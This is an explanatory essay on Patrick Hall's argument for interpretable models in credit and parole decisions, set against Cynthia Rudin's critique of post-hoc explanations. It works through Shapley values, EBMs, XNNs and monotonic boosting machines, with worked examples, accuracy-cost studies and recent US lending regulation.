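# Patrick Hall's Case for Interpretable Machine Learning Models in High-Risk Decisions

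## What Hall argues, and where he differs from Cynthia Rudin

Lenders use machine learning models, which learn patterns from past cases, to estimate who will repay a loan, and parole boards use them to estimate who is likely to reoffend. Patrick Hall, who has built, sold and audited such models, argues that when a prediction can change someone's life, the people responsible for it should use a model they can understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for a stricter version of this position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). They disagree about techniques that explain a model after the fact.

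Hall worked at the software company SAS Institute, then ran data science products at H2O.ai, a machine learning company, and later co-founded BNH.AI, a law firm that dealt with the risks of AI. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he is now principal scientist at his own consultancy, HallResearch.ai, and teaches at the George Washington University School of Business, where he does research to support the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. He also sits on the board of the AI Incident Database, according to UNC Charlotte's speaker biography, *Patrick Hall*.

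### The terms, with one loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model puts the applicant's chance of default at 50%, compared with an average of 20% for all applicants. If the model adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions, no loan officer can trace how the applicant's details led to 50%. The officer cannot trace it either if the model is a simple formula that the vendor keeps secret. Both models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output. If the bank had instead used a short table that assigns points for late payments and high card balances, the applicant could have checked the score by hand. Such a table is an interpretable model, one whose behaviour people can read from its own structure.

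A bank that keeps its black box can still offer a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate technique to explain the model's behaviour after training. Some techniques fit a simple second model, called a surrogate, to the black box's outputs. Others work on the trained model directly. Of these, Hall relies most on the Shapley value, which measures how much one input contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

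Say the bank's model has only two inputs, a late payment and a card balance. With neither known, the best estimate is the average, 20%. Knowing only about the late payment raises the estimate to 35%, knowing only the balance raises it to 25%, and knowing both raises it to 50%. The late payment therefore adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after the balance, an average of 20. The balance adds 5 or 15, an average of 10. Together the two shares make up the 30 points between this applicant and the average one. With more inputs the rule is the same:

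An input's Shapley value is the change in the estimate when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly, and a method called Tree SHAP makes the calculation practical for models made of decision trees.

### The fourth guideline and the reasons for it

Hall states his position most compactly in a workshop paper on AI in financial services, *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019). Hall and his coauthors advise model builders to use explanations to gain understanding, learn how people abuse explanations, check surrogates against explanations that come directly from the model, and use "highly interpretable mechanisms" for life- or mission-critical work, such as decisions about jobs, bail, parole and lending. They call the last guideline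 prudent "today", which leaves room for better methods to change it.

The most persuasive reason Hall and his co-authors give concerns appeals. Every model gets some cases wrong, and a person who wants to contest a decision has to know how the model reached it. They cite Glenn Rodríguez, who according to the New York Times was in a prison in upstate New York in 2016, unable to find out how the program behind his parole denial worked. The program was COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The example fits their argument poorly because COMPAS, as Rudin observes, is secret rather than complicated, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. Rodríguez needed disclosure, and an interpretable model that the vendor kept secret would not have helped him.

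Simplicity does help with a different part of an appeal, finding the mistake, because a prisoner can check three inputs far more easily than the more than 130 that COMPAS takes. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.)

Lenders have a legal reason too. Two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), require them to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. The FCRA extends this duty to insurance and employment decisions, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, lets a lender either state its specific reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them,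 according to the passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The lender must give its principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the wording reproduced in a BankersOnline forum post.

This supports the fourth guideline less than it first seems to. Those provisions require a lender to give the applicant reasons, but they don't stop it from taking those reasons from a post-hoc explanation of a black box. Hall and colleagues recommend Shapley values, which rank the inputs behind each decision, for this purpose. The duty to give reasons favours interpretable models only if reasons taken from a black box are likely to be wrong.

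### The US rules in late 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but regulators have withdrawn much of the related guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, had issued two circulars about notices and complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders that they could not tick a reason on its sample form unless that reason accurately described why they had refused credit. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

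Withdrawing a circular does not amend the regulation it interprets. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect adverse action notices. They narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, restrict special-purpose credit programs and end disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could be held responsible for a policy that harmed one group more than another without a legitimate business justification.

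The end of disparate-impact liability matters to Hall because he wants lenders to test even interpretable models for disparate impact. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims. The courts may still disagree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

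Hall and his co-authors also cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, in a letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The regulators mention interpretability once, saying that "interpretability measures" may be a more practical check for some models than a review of their theory. A bank's risk officer can cite this passage to support using an interpretable model, but not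 as a requirement to use one. Of the lending and model-risk rules Hall relied on in 2019, only the adverse action notice still binds lenders much as it did then.

### Similar applicants, hidden errors

Two of Hall's reasons do not depend on any regulator. One is that an unconstrained model can react sharply to a small difference in a single input, so that two applicants with almost the same finances get opposite answers. Hall and colleagues call this local bias and note that the standard tests miss it because they compare whole groups. Their remedy is to constrain the model, for instance with a monotonicity constraint, which allows the prediction to move in only one direction as one input rises and the others stay fixed. One more missed payment could then never improve an applicant's score.

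The remedy is only partial. A monotonicity constraint determines the direction of a jump but does not limit its size. A decision tree, which Hall counts as interpretable, can still send two applicants who differ by a dollar down different branches, although anyone reading the tree can at least see the cut-off and object to it. The guidelines cite a theoretical paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on the problem, but give no figure for how often real credit models behave this way.

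The other reason is that black boxes hide errors and security flaws. In a medical example from Rudin's paper, researchers noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the machine used rather than the patient's condition. Such a network may do worse at a hospital with different equipment. Hall's own evidence of surprising behaviour comes from image-recognition networks that can be fooled by odd or slightly altered pictures, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a credit model with a couple of dozen named inputs.

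The security case for interpretable models is mixed. Attackers can copy a model by sending it many queries, and can sometimes work out whose records were in the training data. Interpretable models are not immune to either attack. Hall and colleagues warn that releasing explanations along with predictions makes it easier to extract sensitive training data, so openness carries a risk that the fourth guideline does not resolve.

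### Understanding a model and trusting it

Hall rejects the common idea that explanations build trust, because one can understand a model perfectly well and conclude that nobody should use it. Hall and colleagues show this with an unconstrained gradient boosting machine that predicts default in a public set of credit-card records. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, trained in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

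They computed Shapley values across the whole dataset and found that one input, the customer's most recent repayment status, dominated the predictions. Then they looked at the residuals, the gaps between what the model predicted and what customers did. The model often predicted default for people whose latest payment was late but who went on to pay, and it often missed people whose latest payment was on time but who went on to default. The Shapley values let anyone see what drove the model, which Hall and his co-authors call explainable but "likely untrustworthy".

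The residuals do not quite prove that the model relied too heavily on the latest payment. In any model with one strong predictor, the largest errors fall on the customers who break the pattern, and almost any method would have trouble predicting that a late payer will recover. Showing over-reliance would take another model that relied less on the latest payment and predicted better. The example still makes its main point, that nobody could have settled whether to trust the model from the Shapley values alone, without comparing its predictions with outcomes.

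People can also trust a model without understanding it. Banks used neural networks to detect fraud for years before anyone could reliably explain them, and trusted them because they performed well. Hall therefore argues that explanations are for understanding, while trust should come from debugging, which includes residual analysis, what-if tests and security audits, and from testing for disparate impact. Interpretable models have to pass those tests too.

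### Rudin's objection to explanations

Rudin thinks explaining black boxes does harm because it gives people a reason to keep them. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model built to reproduce most of what a black box does. If it reproduced everything, people could discard the black box and use the explanation instead, since they can read it. So if they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people receiving the explanations can't tell which ones are wrong.

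Matching the outputs would not be enough either, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could match the predictions fairly well with a rule that someone will reoffend because he is black. That rule would completely misdescribe the calculation. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this error in its investigation of COMPAS, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call most such explanations "summary statistics" or "trends" instead.

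The argument is very strong against surrogates. It applies less directly to Shapley values, which come from the trained model itself and add up exactly to the prediction. But exact addition still leaves a great deal out, a complaint Rudin makes about explanations in general. Take the two-input loan model again, as lender A's, and compare it with a different model at lender B:

| What is known about the applicant | Lender A's estimate | Lender B's estimate |
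|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 20% | 20% |
| Late payment only | 35% | 40% |
| Card balance only | 25% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

At both lenders the Shapley values are 20 points for the late payment and 10 for the balance. But lender B's model adds the two effects, while in lender A's model each makes the other worse. An applicant deciding whether to pay down the card would want to know which model had turned her down. She can't learn this from the Shapley values, which add up to the correct total but don't show how the model combines the two effects.

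Rudin's other main claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the usual justification for black boxes, is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as tables that record income or prior arrests. She draws partly on her own experience. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions by more. She also reports that three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences match COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She writes that in all her work on health, justice, energy and finance, she has not met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

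Rudin therefore suggests a possible mandate that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Hall's guideline, by contrast, is advice to practitioners.

### Where the two part

Hall takes Rudin's criticism seriously. The guidelines cite her paper for the "known difficulties" of explaining black boxes, and it comes first under "Criticism" in the resource list for a tutorial Hall gave at an O'Reilly conference in 2019. In his 2018 paper *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall grants that companies can use explanations as "faulty safeguards for harmful black-boxes". He recommends using explanations together with interpretable models and tests for bias, rather than in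 place of them.

A blunter reply appeared under the byline of Navdeep Gill, Hall's colleague and co-author on the guidelines. In *H2O World Explainable Machine Learning Discussions Recap*, Gill (2019) calls Rudin's critique well reasoned but "a bit too purist". Gill argues that post-hoc explanations suit the way companies already work, and that lenders owe adverse action notices even when their model is interpretable, but agrees with Rudin that the accuracy trade-off is a myth outside deep learning. The writer claims a code repository that is under Hall's name, so the post may be close to Hall's own view, but this is weak evidence for attributing it to him.

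Hall and colleagues largely agree with Rudin that interpretability is a matter of degree. They deny that it is an "on-off quantity", and Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, in which people can see how all the inputs act together, to models under a light constraint, such as a requirement that the prediction rise with a given input. The remaining questions between them are what to do with lightly constrained models and whether Shapley values add anything to transparent ones.

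Hall's example of a transparent model is a single decision tree that predicts default from the same credit-card records. Its AUC is 0.74, meaning it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 74% of the time; guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Hall and colleagues highlight the path one high-risk customer takes through the tree and set that customer's Shapley values beside it, so the reader sees both the whole tree and a number for each input's contribution. Hall and colleagues ask, rhetorically, whether the two together are not better than either alone.

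Rudin wrote the first version of her paper before the guidelines appeared, but she could reply that the tree needs no separate explanation. The customer's answers to a few questions put them in a high-risk group, and those answers are the reason for the prediction. The Shapley values also give credit to some inputs that are not on the customer's path, because the calculation considers what the tree would predict if some inputs were unknown, and so averages over branches that the customer never reached. Hall and his co-authors regard this as an advantage, since another tree trained on similar data might well have used those inputs, and notices based on Shapley values would stay consistent from one model to the next. Rudin could answer that a notice should give the reasons for this decision by this model.

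For a small tree, Rudin's position seems stronger. Under Regulation B, a lender must give the principal reasons for the action it took, and it would be odd to count an input the tree never used for that applicant. But Hall's practice also ranks the reasons by size, which the path does not, and this helps when a lender has to choose a few reasons out of many.

Hall and colleagues count gradient boosting machines with monotonicity constraints as interpretable, but these can contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to trace an applicant's path through. The constraint guarantees that a worse repayment record never lowers the predicted risk, but it does not show how much the record mattered in a given case. A lender that adopts such a model on Hall's advice will still need Shapley values or a similar method to write its adverse action notices, and will still have to answer Rudin's question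 about whether the reasons in them are the real ones.

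## How the recommended models work

The less a lender can read from the model itself, the more it must rely on explanations. In their guidelines, Hall and colleagues list explainable boosting machines, explainable neural networks and monotonic gradient boosting machines as "highly interpretable" techniques, but a reader can see far more in some than in others. For example, a lender might predict default from three inputs: the applicant's income, the debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value).

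### One curve for each input

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a separate curve for each input. To score an applicant, the lender reads one value off each curve and adds the values to a constant:

score = μ + f₁(income) + f₂(debt-to-income) + f₃(loan-to-value)

The curves can bend in whatever way the data suggest. But everyone with the same loan-to-value ratio gets the same value from f₃, so the score cannot add an extra penalty for people who combine a large loan with heavy debts. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM that usually has a few two-input terms for such combinations:

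g(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The second sum covers only a few chosen pairs of inputs, and the lender can print each pair's term as a coloured grid. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. A score of 0 means 50%, and lower scores mean less risk. Here is one applicant's score, with invented numbers:

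| Part of the model | Applicant's value | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.20 |
| Income | $45,000 | +0.30 |
| Debt-to-income | 46% | +0.70 |
| Loan-to-value | 95% | +0.50 |
| Debt-to-income with loan-to-value | 46% and 95% | +0.20 |
| Total | | −0.50 |

A total of −0.50 corresponds to a 38% chance of default. Suppose the applicant pays off a car loan, which lowers her debt-to-income ratio to 36%, where its curve is at +0.10 and the two-input term is zero. The total falls to −1.30, or a 21% chance of default. She could work this out herself from the printed curves. She could also see that debt and loan size each add more risk when the other is high, which Shapley values would not have shown her. She can't read percentage points off a curve, because the same +0.70 raises a 10% risk to 18% and a 50% risk to 67%.

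*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) describes how an EBM learns its curves. Training begins with one input at a time. The algorithm fits a very small tree that can split only on income, then one for debt-to-income, then one for loan-to-value, and repeats this cycle for many rounds. Each tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. For example, if borrowers with loan-to-value ratios above 90% still default more often than the model predicts, the next loan-to-value tree can split at 90% and raise the score above that point. At the end, the algorithm adds up all the income trees to get the income curve and does the same for the other two inputs, so this stage produces three curves, however many trees it trained.

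The training algorithm next adds the two-input terms. A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 possible pairs, so a quick filter called FAST picks out the promising ones. For each pair, FAST divides borrowers into four groups, using a cut-off on each input, and fits one number per group to the errors left by the curves. It then ranks the pairs by how much this reduces the error, and the algorithm fits full trees for only the top few.

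Each tree produces flat steps, so the finished curve has steps too, with sudden but visible cut-offs like those of a single decision tree. According to InterpretML, the open-source package that includes the EBM, experts in the field can edit the model, so an underwriter could flatten a step with no good reason behind it.

The curves describe the model exactly, but they can mislead someone who takes them as facts about borrowers. The risk is greatest when inputs are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income may well be, since debt-to-income is calculated from income. Hu and colleagues give the example of an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ nearly always have similar values. The product x₁x₂ is then close to x₁², and because training starts with single inputs, both curves bend to fit part of the product before the two-input stage begins.

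In the extreme case, the model might learn x₁ + x₁²/2 + x₂ + x₂²/2. When both inputs are 2, this correctly gives 8. For an unusual case with inputs of 3 and 1, it gives 9 instead of the correct 7. A reader would see two curves and no interaction, although the true relationship is two straight lines and an interaction.

### Curves on weighted sums

An explainable neural network, or XNN, also consists of curves, but each curve takes a weighted sum of the inputs:

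g(x) = μ₀ + Σ γₖ nₖ(Σ βₖⱼ xⱼ)

The network has three layers. The first, the projection layer, uses the weights β to form the weighted sums. If the loan inputs are on a common scale, one sum might be 0.6 × debt-to-income + 0.5 × loan-to-value − 0.2 × income (invented weights), a rough index of financial strain. In the second layer, each sum goes through its own small network, nₖ, which takes in one number and returns one number, so the lender can plot it as a curve. The last layer multiplies each curve by a weight γ and adds the results to the constant μ₀. If every weighted sum contained only one input, the XNN would be a GAM.

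Weighted sums let the network represent interactions without two-input terms. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so two U-shaped curves can reproduce it. The reader then has to work out that the two curves together represent a product.

Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, trained an XNN on data from a known formula and then looked for the parts of that formula in the network's weights and curves. They simulated 100,000 cases from a standard test function:

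10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

They divided the coefficients by five, added noise and a few categorical inputs, and turned the result into a yes-or-no outcome. Five of the trained network's curves had large weights. One depended almost entirely on x₃ and had the expected quadratic shape. Another combined all the inputs, with x₄ and x₅ weighted roughly two to one, as in the formula. The sine term was spread over three curves, at least two of which were noticeably wavy.

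Readers who already know the formula can find its parts in these plots, but others would struggle to get from three curves to sin(πx₁x₂), and nobody knows the formula for loan default. When Gill and colleagues trained an XNN on real mortgages, seven of its ten curves had large weights. One depended almost entirely on income, which a loan officer could explain to an applicant. Another combined the loan-to-value ratio, the length of the introductory rate period, and a marker for loans without such a period, which would be much harder to explain.

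Gill and colleagues also found XNNs highly sensitive to their random starting weights and to the number of cases in each training step. If a second training run produces different curves, a lender's interpretation of the first is partly the result of chance. Training takes so long that modellers may have to choose the inputs by hand. They disclose that the XNN came from Wells Fargo, a customer of and investor in H2O.ai, where Hall and two of his co-authors worked. They add that the bank had no control over the text.

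### Many trees, one direction

An ordinary gradient boosting machine also fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. It starts from a constant prediction, such as the average default rate, then adds a fraction of each tree's output over dozens or hundreds of rounds. Unlike an EBM's trees, each tree can split on any mix of inputs, so the trees don't add up to one curve per input.

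A monotonic gradient boosting machine keeps this procedure but restricts the splits. Suppose the lender requires that predicted risk never fall as the loan-to-value ratio rises. Each possible split on that ratio sends borrowers with lower ratios to the left and those with higher ratios to the right, and gives each side a value to add to the score. The algorithm rejects any split whose left value is higher than its right value, under the rules that Gill and colleagues set out in an appendix. If several borrowers with ratios above 95% happened to repay, the best-fitting split might add 0.35 below 95% and only 0.20 above it. An ordinary gradient boosting machine would use that split, but the monotonic one uses the best split that satisfies the rule, perhaps one at 80% that adds −0.10 on the left and +0.30 on the right.

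Checking each split separately is not enough. The algorithm might go on to split the left branch at 60% and the right branch at 90%, with both new splits in the correct order, and still end up with a lower value just above 80% than just below it. To prevent this, it takes the midpoint of the first split's two values, (−0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.10, as a boundary. Values in the left branch must stay below 0.10, and values in the right branch must be at least 0.10. The numbers here are invented:

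| Loan-to-value ratio | Each split checked separately | With the boundary at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 60% to 80% | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| 80% to 90% | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Above 90% | +0.45 | +0.45 |

In the middle column, risk falls as a borrower's ratio rises above 80%, while in the last column it never falls. If every tree's output rises or stays level as the ratio goes up, so does their sum, and converting the sum to a probability preserves the order.

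The lender therefore knows the direction of each constrained input's effect without examining any trees, but can see very little else. In a notebook on the credit-card records, Hall (2017) trained a monotonic model on 23 inputs and kept 101 trees, each up to 15 levels deep. A tree of that depth can have up to 32,768 endpoints, more than the 20,946 customers in the training data. Each customer's prediction is the sum of the results from 101 paths, each combining up to 15 conditions.

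### Average curves and individual curves

To find out how such a model behaves, Hall uses plots that he calculates from its predictions. A partial dependence curve shows the average effect of one input. To draw it for the credit limit, he sets every customer's limit to the same amount, leaves their other inputs alone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other amounts. An individual conditional expectation curve, or individual curve for short, comes from the same steps for a single customer. These are some of the predicted default rates from Hall's notebook:

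| Credit limit (New Taiwan dollars) | Average of all customers | Customer at the 50th percentile of risk | Customer at the 80th percentile | Riskiest customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26.7% | 17.6% | 48.2% | 96.3% |
| 59,500 | 24.3% | 16.3% | 33.8% | 94.4% |
| 208,000 | 21.5% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 93.9% |
| 505,000 | 19.4% | 8.7% | 31.4% | 93.5% |

The constraint holds in every column, but the size of the effect varies widely. The first increase in the limit lowers the average prediction by about 2 points and the prediction for the customer at the 80th percentile by more than 14. For the riskiest customer, no increase makes much difference. A lender who looked only at the average curve would see the right direction but misjudge the size of the effect for almost every customer.

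Without a constraint, even the direction of an input's effect can differ from person to person. Gill and colleagues found this in their mortgage model, a monotonic gradient boosting machine that predicts whether a loan is high-priced, with an annual percentage rate at least 1.5 points above an estimate for similar loans. They required the prediction to rise with debt-to-income and loan-to-value and to fall with income, but did not constrain property value. The average curve for property value rose, but among the borrowers they plotted at or below the 40th percentile of risk, some curves fell steadily and others went up and down. The high predictions for the riskiest borrowers had apparently pulled the average up. Someone relying on the average curve could therefore have wrongly told a low-risk borrower that a more expensive property raises the prediction.

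Gill and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Property value may interact with other inputs, or the model may have fitted noise, since the data contain few expensive properties. The constraints may also be the cause, because a model that cannot fit a strong pattern through a constrained input can fit part of it through an unconstrained one. The EBM's developers report a similar effect in *Monotone models*, a GitHub thread started by a user called Garve. When they enforced monotonicity during boosting, models tended to compensate through correlated inputs.

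A weakness of the plots is that setting everyone's loan-to-value ratio to 95% creates borrowers who may not exist, such as people with a tiny loan on an expensive house. Hall warns that the average curve can mislead when inputs interact or correlate strongly. He plots individual curves over it because curves that clearly diverge from it can signal a problem.

### When the constraint is wrong

The value of a constraint depends on the reason for it. Gill and colleagues chose theirs from knowledge of lending. In the credit-card notebook, Hall chose each constraint by whether the input had a positive or negative correlation with default, and some of the correlations were close to zero. Age had a correlation of 0.014, so the model could never predict a lower risk for an older customer than for an otherwise identical younger one, even if risk fell through middle age and rose later. Marital status,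 coded 1 for married, 2 for single and 3 for other, had a correlation of −0.024, so the model had to treat single people as no riskier than married people, and "other" as no riskier than single, although the order of the codes is arbitrary.

The constraint on the latest bill is more worrying. The bill's correlation with default was −0.020, so the constraint prevented a larger bill from ever increasing the predicted risk. Hall suggests that wealthy customers may run up large bills and pay them off reliably. He also noticed that customers with negative bills defaulted more often, possibly because the data recorded written-off debts as negative bills. He says this would need more debugging in an important application. If the records are wrong, the constraint builds the error into the model.

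Even sensible constraints can miss problems that involve two inputs, because each constraint covers only one. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, describe a model that counts payments 30 to 59 days late and payments more than 60 days late. One shorter delay gives a default risk of 0.2, one longer delay gives 0.3, and two longer delays give 0.4. If the training data include nobody with one of each, a purely additive model can fit the data perfectly and still give that person a risk of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Although both risk curves are easy to read and rise as they should, a borrower in that position could lower her predicted risk from 0.5 to 0.4 by leaving the shorter debt unpaid until it, too, passed 60 days. To prevent this, Chen and Ye add a constraint that an extra long delay must always add at least as much risk as an extra short one.

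### Interpretable, or only better behaved?

Hall has long considered monotonic models interpretable. In *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017) rank the interpretability of models by the kind of function they learn, with linear functions first, then curved but monotonic functions, then functions that can change direction. They argue that when a model's output can move in only one direction as each input increases, a lender can usually generate reasons for a refusal automatically. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* likewise presents monotonicity constraints as a way to make models interpretable from the start.

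A later O'Reilly book that Hall co-wrote makes more of a distinction between two approaches. The introduction to its chapter on credit models, *Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost*, describes additive models, including the EBM, as having "near-total explainability". It then describes a second approach, which allows complex interactions while controlling complexity.

If an interpretable model is one whose behaviour people can read from its own structure, a monotonic gradient boosting machine is interpretable only in the direction of each constrained input's effect. The size of an effect and the way inputs combine have to come from post-hoc explanations, so a machine with hundreds of deep trees is more accurately described as "better behaved" than as interpretable. Gill and colleagues' method supports this reading. They examine the XNN by plotting its weights and curves, which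 are parts of the network. To assess what they call the "intrinsic interpretability" of the monotonic machine, they use partial dependence and individual curves, which their abstract lists among post-hoc techniques.

Better model behaviour is still worth having, partly because it makes the explanations more useful. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compares Shapley-based explanations for gradient boosting machines with and without monotonicity constraints. The unconstrained models gave consumers nonsensical reasons that could have harmed anyone who acted on them, while the constrained ones gave reasons people could use to improve their scores. The constraint guarantees that if a notice gives a high loan-to-value ratio as a reason, a larger deposit will not raise the predicted risk as long as the applicant's other inputs stay the same. But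 the deposit may not lower that risk by much, as the riskiest customer in Hall's table shows.

A lender can make a model with monotonicity constraints easier to read by also limiting each path through its trees to two inputs. The sum of the trees then breaks down into single-input curves and two-input terms, as in an EBM, and the total still moves only in the required directions. However, the model can no longer capture patterns that depend on three or more inputs at once.

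## What the constraints cost and what they deliver

A constrained model cannot fit every pattern in the data, so it may predict less accurately. Most studies measure this loss as a drop in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC and still greatly overestimate every borrower's risk.

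### The mortgage test

In their 2020 study, Gill, Hall and colleagues measured how much the constraints reduced predictive performance. They trained four models on 160,338 US mortgages to predict which were high-priced, then tested them on another 39,662. The models were an unconstrained boosting machine, an unconstrained neural network, and a constrained version of each, which were a monotonic boosting machine and an XNN.

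| Type of model | AUC without constraints | AUC with constraints | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.828 | 0.814 | 1.7% |
| Neural network | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.3% |

Out of 1,000 random pairs of one high-priced loan and one ordinary loan, the monotonic boosting machine would put about 14 more in the wrong order than the unconstrained one. The losses were smaller on the simulated data, where the boosting machine's AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.842 with the constraints, and the XNN, at 0.851, slightly beat the ordinary network's 0.850.

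A lender choosing among the four mortgage models would probably worry more that the monotonic machine trailed the ordinary neural network by 0.057. Gill and colleagues converted categories and missing values into numbers so that the neural networks could use them, and they suggest that this held the trees back. They also suggest that the constraints stopped the monotonic machine from learning how the loan-to-value ratio interacts with other inputs. The machine relied heavily on that ratio and made little use of income.

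Neither the constraints nor the data preparation explains most of the gap. The unconstrained boosting machine was already 0.043 behind the neural network, so the constraints can explain only the remaining 0.014. Boosting machines that Gill and colleagues trained without the data preparation reached an AUC of about 0.81, below 0.828. Boosted trees usually do at least as well as ordinary neural networks on tables like this one, so something else in the set-up may have lowered their scores. Whatever the cause, using a boosting machine instead of the neural network reduced AUC about three times as much as adding the constraints did.

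### Five credit datasets

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, repeated the boosting comparison on five public datasets with three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). For each dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with monotonicity constraints and one without, using the same cases and choosing settings from the same range. The losses below are averages over the three libraries.

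| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Relative AUC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

The constraints barely reduced predictive performance on the two largest datasets. With that many cases, a boosting machine learns without help that late payers are riskier, so a constraint mostly removes random fluctuations from the fitted relationship. The model also has enough data to find other patterns in its unconstrained inputs. The Polish models could compensate much less, because Koklev constrained nearly two thirds of their inputs and the training data contained only about 350 bankruptcies.

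A large dataset does not guarantee a small loss, though. Gill and colleagues had more training cases than Give Me Some Credit contains and constrained only four of their ten inputs, but their boosting machine still lost 1.7%. The loss also depends on whether the constraints are true of the data. Koklev tested this by reversing them, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss with XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%.

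On the Polish data, however, reversing the constraints made the loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev concludes that constraints in either direction hurt performance on these data. Alternatively, the "correct" directions may have fit these companies poorly. They came from general knowledge of financial ratios, and a ratio that signals health at ordinary values may signal trouble at extreme ones.

The AUC also understates how much the constraints worsened the Polish models. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and a lender would care most about the few that look riskiest. The precision-recall score suits this better because it measures what share of the flagged companies really fail as more are flagged. It fell by 14% to 16%, depending on the library. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got about 13% worse. That would matter to a bank that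 uses the probabilities to set interest rates or capital reserves, even if the ranking had barely changed.

Hall uses the Taiwan credit-card data in his own examples. Koklev constrained only nine inputs in these data, each with a clear economic direction, and recommends leaving inputs such as age unconstrained because their effect is often U-shaped. Hall's notebook set its constraints, including the one for age, by the sign of each correlation, so its loss could well be larger than 1.1%.

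### Additive models against black boxes

Monotonic boosting machines are the least readable of the models Hall recommends, so any accuracy lost by using a fully additive model matters more to his argument. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of GAM, including the EBM, with six common models on twelve datasets. On the seven classification tasks, the best GAM's F1 score was never more than 0.012 below that of the best black box. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. The EBM was the best interpretable model on all five tasks of predicting a quantity, and the best model of any kind on two of them.

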